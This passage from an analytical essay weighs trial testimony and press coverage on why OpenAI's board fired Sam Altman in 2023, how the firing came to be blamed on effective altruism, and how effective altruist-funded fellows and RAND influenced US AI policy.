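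Much of the later evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, alleging that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). She said the evidence for the finding was so substantial that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Musk said he would appeal (PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

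The verdict did not settle why the board fired Altman. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) points out that the jurors never reached the merits of Musk's allegations. A ruling on them would not have settled the question either, because the allegations were about OpenAI's promises as a charity, and the firing came up mainly as evidence of how Altman ran OpenAI.

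Toner and McCauley testified by video. Toner attributed the firing to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. She said she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter because she was used to the board knowing little. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

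ChatGPT came out a year before the firing, so its release cannot have been the immediate cause, but it fits a pattern. Zilis confirmed that the board was extremely concerned that nobody had told it about the launch. She is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

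Toner and McCauley have an interest in justifying the decision, since they lost their board seats over it. But the explanation they gave in 2026 matches what the board said on 17 and 19 November 2023, so they did not invent it for the trial.

Altman denies having been dishonest. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He said that he was not trying to deceive the board, that there had been "misunderstandings", and that the firing was an "incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so" (DW). Altman and the directors may each have sincerely believed their own account. The directors did not hold a proper inquiry in 2023, which would have put each accusation to him while memories were fresh.

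### The 52-page memo

According to Toner, the process that led to the firing began when Sutskever confided in her about Altman. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before the firing, but it had not seemed feasible while most of the board was clearly friendly to Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession for various reasons. These departures explain the timing better than a sudden discovery about a dangerous model would.

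After Sutskever talked to the independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, but possibly from all three. He responded with a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. When asked in the deposition what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever said, "Termination." He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

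He sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman, who he thought "would just find a way to make" the discussions about his conduct "disappear" (Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*).

Much of the memo depended on Murati, who supplied most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots. Sutskever wrote, for example, that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check with Lightcap. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to other colleagues, but he did not know whether they ever had. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to people named in the memo himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He added that he had since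 learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Murati and Sutskever were not independent witnesses to everything in the memo, because on some points Sutskever only repeated what Murati had said. But he also had firsthand experience, and testified that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

Murati stood by her criticisms in recorded testimony shown to the jury in May 2026. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. She had made some of her complaints long before the firing. In a document from September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, she wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn". She called her concerns "completely management related".

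Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that the board's process could not be trusted. Sutskever, however, said he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", Reuters reported. Both accounts may be true, since she could have discussed removing him without wanting the board to do it suddenly and without explanation. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she didn't realize that she was the wind", and had refused to tell her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision.

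Sutskever had little to gain by attacking Altman. He said in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. This makes him fairly credible when he says he believed Altman was lying, but it doesn't make the hearsay he collected more reliable.

He also criticized the board, saying that the process "was rushed" because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". This agrees with WilmerHale's criticism, even though he had wanted the same result as the board. More experienced directors might have interviewed the people named in the memo, made sure that Murati would support them in public, and prepared an explanation for the staff.

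### How much did safety matter?

The directors could have had any of three motives for firing Altman. A safety motive would be that they believed his decisions were making AI more dangerous, for example by releasing systems too soon. An oversight motive would be that they couldn't supervise a chief executive whose word they didn't trust. An effective altruist motive would be to serve the movement's beliefs or its allies.

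The first two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a hospital's board dismisses the hospital's director for giving it false infection figures. The board may do so even if no patient was harmed, because it can't do its job without accurate figures. But the lie is as serious as it is because the figures are about patients' safety.

One dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model released in November 2023. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing" (*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*). Sutskever listed the episode under lying in his memo.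 But he had not asked Kwon about it, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed a review.

Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely said that none was needed. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. Musk's side was paying Schizer, and his answer depended on the assumption being true. Still, a director who believed Murati would have had good reason to be alarmed, regardless of the director's own view of the model.

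Several witnesses linked their distrust of Altman to the future of AI. McCauley said that doubts about the board's oversight were growing as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit, but did not want his "hand on agi". She was describing their view in the middle of an argument, and they might have put it differently.

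This evidence doesn't contradict WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety and the pace of development did not lead to the firing. The directors seem to have worried less about anything OpenAI was selling in 2023 than about who would be in charge of much more powerful systems later. Toner was probably right that no dispute over safety caused the firing, but safety was a large part of why the directors thought honesty mattered so much in this job.

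In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever called publishing it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He discussed her possible departure from the board with Altman and at one point supported it.

The paper confirms that Toner was unhappy with OpenAI's approach. It probably contributed to the firing mainly through Altman's reaction, if Toner is right that he lied to other directors to try to remove her. If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, the four votes against him would have fallen to three out of six, too few to fire him. Toner therefore had a personal reason to act quickly, as well as a principled one. But Sutskever had been willing to see her go only weeks before he voted with her, which is not how members of the same secret faction usually behave.

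Critics have focused most on something Toner said after the firing. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in even more direct words, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She later defended the idea in her interview with the Wall Street Journal. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

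The remark is weak evidence of why Toner voted as she did, because she made it after the vote. It was also less outlandish than it sounds. OpenAI had told its investors in 2019 that they might lose everything for the sake of the mission, and a board that can never risk the company's survival can't really put the mission first. But Toner was talking to people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI. She does not seem to have persuaded them that keeping Altman would be worse than losing the company, and nearly all of them sided with him.

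### The talks with Anthropic

Late in his deposition, Sutskever described an attempt to merge OpenAI with Anthropic on the weekend after the firing, most likely on Saturday 18 November. Toner told the other directors on a call about a proposal for the two companies to merge and for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* was the first to report this testimony.

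The directors then had a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. He was "very unhappy" about a merger. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He gave this account to OpenAI's lawyer, who had also asked him about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy.

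Toner publicly disputed Sutskever's account soon after the deposition came out. "This part is false," she wrote. She said she had not arranged the call with Anthropic, and she disputed that the other directors had supported a merger. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Sutskever had said she suggested it, which goes further than his testimony. Toner did not deny that the call took place, and Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the board had met Anthropic about the proposal.

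The directors probably did not fire Altman in order to hand OpenAI to Anthropic. If that had been the plan, they would presumably have settled the practical obstacles to a merger beforehand. They would also have needed the vote of Sutskever, who opposed the merger. They replaced Altman with Murati and then Shear, neither of whom came from Anthropic. The merger talks do look suspicious, because a deal would have given Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded and which had ties to effective altruism, control of its main competitor. But by Saturday OpenAI had lost its chief executive and its president, and since 2019 its leaders had openly contemplated merging with an organization that shared its values.

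None of the directors has given effective altruism as a reason for the firing, though a director with that motive might well not say so. Their actions are better evidence. Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year and wrote the case against him, largely from Murati's material and probably at D'Angelo's request. Toner and McCauley supplied two of the four votes. Their beliefs may have made them readier to dismiss a chief executive they did not trust, and slower to give in when the staff revolted. But Sutskever also judged Altman by what his conduct meant for safe AGI. Building safe AGI was OpenAI's official purpose, so a director who took it seriously could have voted the same way without knowing anything about effective altruism.

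## How did the firing become a story about effective altruism?

In November 2023, almost none of the evidence about the directors' reasons for firing Altman was public. The directors accused him of not being candid but gave no examples, and they said little more while investors and employees publicly took his side. Journalists had to work from what they could look up, mostly the directors' biographies. Two of the four directors had ties to effective altruism. On 2 November, fifteen days before the firing, a jury had convicted the movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

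### A liability before the firing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 November that OpenAI's leaders and other employees had already feared the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". They were worried partly about Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy. Two days before the firing, they discussed the problem in an internal chat channel that included Sutskever. One senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the Journal took to mean distancing OpenAI further from the movement.

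Some people at OpenAI were already blaming effective altruism for an image problem before the firing, which is different from fearing that effective altruists would take over the company. Some online commentators guessed that the chat had turned Sutskever against Altman by exposing the real reason for the effort to remove Toner. It may have added to his distrust, but he later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

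A few days before the firing, VentureBeat published an article about the board's power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. It noted that D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had "all been tied" to effective altruism. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "None of our board members are effective altruists," in a statement reprinted in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023). The spokesperson added that the outside directors dealt with the movement only on AI safety, or "to offer the perspective of someone not closely involved in the group".

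Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* mocked this denial while Altman was still chief executive. It pointed out that Toner had written a post for an effective altruist website in 2020 and that McCauley had sat on the board of one of the movement's main charities. It also named Bankman-Fried as the most famous effective altruist and described the whole movement as a plan to get rich and give the money away, though that describes only one part of it, earning to give. The directors' ties, the doubtful denial and the comparison with FTX had therefore all appeared in one short article before the board fired Altman.

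### Ten days of explanations

Two early statements gave people reason to be cautious about blaming the firing on a dispute over safety. On Saturday 18 November Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". He called it a breakdown in communication. When Shear became interim chief executive, he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning and that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Neither man was present for the vote, but both had heard from the directors.

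Other reporting, though, made a safety dispute a reasonable guess that weekend. The Information found that employees had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, and the technology journalist Kara Swisher described a clash between the company's profit-seeking side and its more cautious nonprofit side. Effective altruism was the movement best known for worrying about AI, and many writers inferred from a safety dispute that it was behind the firing, without further evidence.

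On Monday 20 November, Roberts (2023), an editor at Fortune, wrote in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* that FTX and OpenAI, two startups that each had a founder named Sam, had imploded in successive Novembers. He called this a coincidence but found "a notable overlap" in the two companies' links to effective altruism. He admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed and that he could not tell whether Sutskever belonged to it, though the headline expressed no such doubt. Roberts also quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who had attacked the firing "if" it was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down).

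In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece for The Information, Vinod Khosla unequivocally blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication. He disclosed that he was OpenAI's first venture investor, so he stood to lose money if the company fell apart. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* suggested that the real story might be the board's fears about safety, and traced these to the movement's "outsized influence" in Silicon Valley. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* divided the industry into "doomers", many of them influenced by effective altruism, and "boomers", who play down the danger.

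The fullest argument appeared in the Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, an opinion piece published while Altman was still out of a job. It argued that because an OpenAI executive had ruled out malfeasance, the board's complaint about candor must be a pretext and the directors' ideology must be the real reason. But the executive's words match a sentence in Lightcap's message that also ruled out safety practices, and the article quoted only the part about malfeasance. A breakdown in communication is also compatible with a complaint that Altman was not candid.

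Semafor made a different accusation around 21 November, the day Altman's return was agreed. It wrote that effective altruism's "strange detachment from practical expertise" had helped make the firing a mess. It used Bankman-Fried as a second example, because he too had surrounded himself with effective altruists and ignored ordinary rules about risk. Lovely replied the next day that Semafor had not told its readers about its own history with Bankman-Fried, who had once been its biggest outside investor, with $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch.

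The Wall Street Journal gave the story its most influential form. In the headline of *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, published on 22 November, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) said this belief had "fueled the blowup at OpenAI". In the subheading, which the Benton Institute (2023) preserved in a digest, they presented Altman's removal as a sign of effective altruism's power and said the movement believed that AI companies had to slow down. A version dated 24 November named the movement in a new headline, *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley*.

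By 26 November the British magazine Spiked was calling the movement a cult. In *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, Orlowski compared it to a cross between the QAnon conspiracy theory and Mensa, the high-IQ society. He said Bankman-Fried's arrest had left other billionaires, chiefly Moskovitz, to "take up the slack", but Moskovitz and Tuna had been the larger donors all along. He also said the board "consists of EA enthusiasts", which was untrue of Altman and Brockman, who were on it until the firing, and unsupported for D'Angelo.

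Orlowski's claim that OpenAI "was founded on the principles of EA" also appears in a library abstract of the Journal's article. OpenAI's founders did worry about dangerous AI, as effective altruists did, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds groups linked to the movement, told Semafor that the crisis showed the fragility of "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". But Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, wrote in 2017 that it had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks at its launch. OpenAI had stressed spreading AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure. If the founders had been putting the movement's principles into practice, they would hardly have started with a position that its largest funder disputed.

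Tech Monitor reported that Toner, on resigning, said the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI down, but some publications continued to link the firing to effective altruism. A week later Fortune (2023) described the movement's caution about AGI as apparently "at the core of the clash". Columbia Journalism Review wrote that people saw Toner as a leading figure in effective altruism. In 2024 The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* paired Bankman-Fried's fraud with the firing, and said the movement had "reportedly" driven the directors to carry it out over safety.

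Bankman-Fried's conviction was a good reason to ask whom effective altruists trusted with power, but it could not explain why four OpenAI directors fired Sam Altman. Lovely thought the two cases were almost opposites. Leaders of the movement had kept working with Bankman-Fried after colleagues warned them that he was dishonest, whereas OpenAI's directors removed a founder they distrusted. The directors more closely resembled the Alameda employees who tried and failed to force Bankman-Fried out in 2018.

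### The directors' documented ties

McCauley had the most formal tie to effective altruism. She served with MacAskill on the board of the British arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. She and Toner were also on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that grew out of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and spoken at several of the movement's conferences. Her employer in 2023, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, had received nearly $100 million from Open Philanthropy, by the Daily Beast's count. The article overstated her role when it said that she had "likely directed a large part" of some $300 million in grants related to AI risk. Its evidence was a profile that linked her work to growth in Open Philanthropy's giving from $10 million to over $200 million a year.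 But Open Philanthropy also funded many other causes, and she could have helped it grow without choosing its grants.

D'Angelo's ties were much weaker. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Semafor counted these among "deep ties" to effective altruism. Lovely asked several longtime effective altruists, and none thought D'Angelo was one. He also searched the movement's main forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Such a search can miss private beliefs, but D'Angelo's known connections are what one would expect of any early Facebook executive.

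Writers linked Sutskever to effective altruism through his opinions. Semafor said his views on AI were "generally sympathetic" to the movement. Others repeated a story from The Atlantic that he had burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals. Lovely asked whether Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking, who also worried about superintelligent machines, would count as sympathizers. If fear of AI made someone an effective altruist, Altman would be one too, because he had signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

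Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant had created a more direct connection. OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed a larger partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and, with one other director, oversee the company's work on safety and governance. He expected to argue for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, study of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came soon, a company building it would matter far more than groups that only studied the risks.

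OpenAI listed Karnofsky in early 2018 as one of four directors, with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He later left, and his seat went to Toner, according to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten reproduced in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Tasha McCauley*. It is therefore reasonable to say that Open Philanthropy's money helped give the movement a lasting place on the board, but the succession did not make Toner the grantmaker's representative in 2023. The grant was for three years, its announcement included no right to name a successor, and only OpenAI's directors, including Altman, could elect her.

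Given these ties, the statement that no director was an effective altruist was misleading at best. The company may have meant only that none of them used the label. The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, that many people in technology dropped the label after FTX collapsed, while the movement's social networks, values and vocabulary persisted. But "not closely involved" is not a fair description of a board member of the movement's central charity. Still, the denial is weak evidence that the directors hid anything, because it came from the company while Altman was running it, and Gizmodo needed only public web pages to dispute it.

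### From ties to a motive

Most of the coverage relied on some version of this argument:

1. The directors who fired Altman had ties to effective altruism.
2. People with such ties share a doctrine about AI.
3. The doctrine favors slowing AI down.
4. So the doctrine caused the firing.

The claim about ties to effective altruism is true of Toner and McCauley, but they had only two of the four votes needed. D'Angelo and Sutskever, who had no strong ties to the movement, voted the same way. With so few people this proves little, but a writer could not have told from the votes alone who belonged to the movement. That may be why Semafor stretched the term to cover D'Angelo and Sutskever.

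Hao makes the best case for a shared doctrine. She writes that effective altruists around San Francisco largely worked, lived and dated among themselves, and that newcomers quickly absorbed a wider set of beliefs. Users of online forums urged people to take jobs as watchdogs at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She says the movement's recruits helped refill OpenAI's safety teams after Dario Amodei and others left to found Anthropic. Somebody who spent years in this community would probably have learned to take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously.

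Effective altruists who agreed that AI was dangerous disagreed about what to do. In online discussions that weekend, one called the firing a disaster and begged anyone who knew Toner or McCauley to ask them to reconsider. Another was glad of it, if the directors had acted over safety. The settlement that restored Altman kept D'Angelo on the board and added Larry Summers (MacLellan, 2023, *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*). Few people saw Summers's appointment as a victory for the movement. According to Astral Codex Ten, he had said he believed in effective altruism but did not seem much concerned about AI risk.

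Critics had better evidence that these directors wanted to go slower. In her October 2023 paper, Toner and her coauthors praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, which avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Shear, whom the directors chose as interim chief executive, had said in September that he would cut the pace of AI development from "a 10 to a two". The Daily Beast emphasized this choice. But the directors had first picked Murati, who ran OpenAI's product work, and Shear said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

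The movement had no settled policy of slowing AI. Only some effective altruists held that position, but the Journal attributed it to all of them in its subheading. The movement's largest funder had given $30 million to a company that was trying to build AGI, and Karnofsky did not plan to argue for slowing down there. Hao writes that Amodei wanted to develop AI faster while limiting how widely people used it.

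Even if all the directors wanted slower progress, they might have fired Altman for another reason. Lovely asked whether the two effective altruists, Toner and McCauley, had somehow infected the other two with their insularity. Those other two, D'Angelo and Sutskever, had helped found companies worth billions of dollars and held senior jobs at them. If they had their own reasons for firing Altman, effective altruism was not necessary to explain their votes, and Toner and McCauley could have shared those reasons.

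Hao's account suggests a more modest and more plausible argument. She writes that Amodei saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as more than ordinary executive scheming, because he thought it could endanger humanity. Toner and McCauley may have reasoned the same way, but so might anyone who feared AI, including the many people outside effective altruism who did.

Semafor's complaint about competence has held up better than the claims about motive. Sutskever later blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. Lovely also thought the movement should respect experience more, though he called it a stretch to put most of the blame there. Effective altruist doctrine did not require the directors to leave employees and investors without an explanation.

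### From Toner to Anthropic in five steps

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, used a more elaborate form of the argument from ties when she questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. Her questions went from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky, his wife Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario, and finally Anthropic. She then asked about Toner's paper and, later, the brief talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic.

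| Link | Is it true? | What kind of tie is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Toner to Open Philanthropy | Yes, she used to work there | A former job |
| Open Philanthropy to Karnofsky | Yes, he had led it | A senior post |
| Karnofsky to Daniela Amodei | Yes, they were engaged by March 2017 and later married | A marriage |
| Daniela to Dario Amodei | Yes, though Eddy first said they were married to each other | Brother and sister |
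| The Amodeis to Anthropic | Yes, they were among its founders | Ownership and leadership |

Eddy also asked whether Karnofsky was associated with Anthropic. Sutskever thought he had been at some point but was not sure. Karnofsky joined the company's staff in 2025, more than a year after the firing, so that job cannot have influenced Toner's vote.

Toner could probably have reached Anthropic's leaders easily through these connections, and a careful board would have wanted to discuss the connections before any merger talks. But they don't show whether she tried to help Anthropic's leaders. Her old job gave her no duty to Karnofsky's wife or to his brother-in-law's company.

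The same method connects Altman to Anthropic in fewer steps. Dario and Daniela Amodei had both worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky had served on its board with Altman. Yet nobody concludes that Altman was serving Anthropic, and his relationship with Dario Amodei had turned hostile. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a New York Times report that Amodei and other researchers, before leaving to found Anthropic, asked the board to push Altman out.

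Sutskever's memo, which made the case for removing Altman, is evidence against seeing that failed attempt and the 2023 firing as one long campaign. One of its complaints was that Altman had not taken a firm position when Dario Amodei, who later led Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that Amodei's conditions were, as far as he knew, unfair, and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

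## How did reporters cover AI safety advocates before and after the two events?

Journalists were investigating effective altruists' influence in Washington before OpenAI's board fired Altman, so the firing cannot have started this reporting, though it may have helped it spread. Politico published its main article on the subject on 13 October 2023, eleven months after FTX collapsed and five weeks before the firing. The headline was about a "billionaire-backed network of AI advisers" that had taken over the capital.

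The timing doesn't show how much FTX contributed. Bankman-Fried was on trial in New York when the article appeared, which may have made editors keener on stories about his movement. But Politico had run a similar story in March 2022, before FTX fell, about Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, paying for associates to work in the White House science office. Congress had also begun to consider AI laws after the success of ChatGPT, which was a more obvious reason for the coverage in 2023.

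Advocates were also giving reporters more to write about. A week after Politico's article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded groups that had appeared in recent months, most of them linked to effective altruism. One was the AI Policy Institute, which had already met two dozen lawmakers. Its founder, Daniel Colson, had once helped run a project to start effective altruist groups at every college, but had recently tried to distance himself from the movement. Matsakis mentioned Bankman-Fried's arrest in explaining why. FTX may have fed the coverage indirectly, by leading advocates to play down an embarrassing connection that reporters could then uncover.

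### How Horizon chose, paid and placed its fellows

Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, wrote the October article. Lazzaro (2023) summarized it in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on for AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees helping to develop AI rules.

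The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, runs the fellowship. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the program in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI and then at the Georgetown technology policy center where Toner also worked. While hiring there, he found that engineers who knew AI well were risky hires because they had no policy experience.

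Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works. Fellows then talk to offices and think tanks that might host them, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays for a placement of one or two years. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates earned $70,000, far less than an AI company would pay. The fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. One fellow helped run the government's free COVID test and mask program, and others studied subjects including bias in AI tools and biotechnology in Russia.

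Open Philanthropy started the program on a trial basis and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 class. Zwetsloot said that he had run it independently from the beginning, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. His statement answers the suspicion that Open Philanthropy gives the fellows orders, but a funder doesn't need to do that if the program attracts people who already agree with it. The effective altruism movement's website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading of global catastrophic risks, so some applicants probably arrive with the movement's concerns.

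Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly" is mostly wrong, because Open Philanthropy published its grants and Horizon listed its fellows on its website. The government's own records were less complete. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people to work temporarily in federal offices, and congressional auditors warned in 2022 that the federal personnel agency lacked complete data on the law's use, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

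Some of Horizon's donors are harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists about $30 million in gifts between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million (39%). Most of the rest came through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let people give without being named in such filings. That money could include more from Moskovitz, or gifts from people with no interest in effective altruism. The filings therefore don't show whether Horizon had become less dependent on its original funder, as Zwetsloot had planned.

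### Did distant risks crowd out present harms?

Several of Politico's sources objected less to the fellows' salaries than to the ideas they might bring. They made the common argument that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, complained of a push to treat long-term risk as the only thing that matters. He also thought that limiting who could work on "risky" AI would favor the companies already ahead.

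Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, gave Politico the opposite prediction. He wrote that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help start-ups and independent researchers whose less dangerous systems would be exempt. Both predictions could be right, but about different companies. Suppose a license costs $5 million and applies only to the largest models. A start-up that makes small models would pay nothing and gain a little on its larger rivals, while one that wants to build a large model would have to raise $5 million, which OpenAI could easily afford.

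Congress then passed no major law on either distant or present AI risks, so its record is poor evidence that distant risks crowded out present ones. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported in September 2024 that lawmakers and lobbyists attributed the lack of progress to the industry's own campaign. About 460 organizations lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as the year before. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in 2022. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

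Money is an imperfect measure of influence, since a fellow in a senator's office may sway policy as much as several lobbyists who have to ask for a meeting. But companies strongly opposed rules on present harms, and those rules might well have failed even if nobody in Washington had heard of effective altruism.

In December 2023 Bordelon scrutinized the industry in the same way, in an article about congressional AI fellows funded by companies including Google and Microsoft. The article drew much less attention from the movement's critics, although those companies had a more direct financial interest in what Congress did.

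### RAND and the executive order

Bordelon's reporting on RAND, a large think tank that does much of its research for the US government, came closer to showing influence over an actual decision. Section 4 of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. On 16 December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in that section.

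RAND had several connections to the movement. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded the Georgetown center where Zwetsloot worked, and he later sat on Horizon's board. When the order was being prepared, he was one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter to Matheny that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

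RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described its role in Biden's executive order as ordinary think tank work. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes him as saying that RAND does research and then shares it. RAND also said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz accused RAND of minimizing its part, pointing out that a RAND official had made six recommendations to Congress in September 2023 and that all six ended up in the order.

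Such a match is only suggestive, because other people may have recommended the same things. Better evidence comes from Matheny, who said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a major executive action expected the following week, according to a later Washington Examiner report. RAND clearly influenced the order, and a funder with strong views on AI risk was paying for some of RAND's work. But the president's staff chose what to use. The influence also didn't last very long, since Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

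Critics also disagreed about which risks the order favored. The researchers who spoke to Politico feared that the network would draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination, while Cruz complained that the order paid such harms too much attention. He objected that Vice President Harris had defined the risks of AI to include threats to individuals, communities and vulnerable groups as well as to humanity, and he predicted that officials would use the order to censor speech. If effective altruists had tried to keep the administration's AI policy focused on extinction, they had failed.

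### The standards agency

Biden's order gave much of the work on testing AI to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute. On 14 December 2023 six members of the House science committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research. They warned that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They asked for a briefing on how NIST would award the money.

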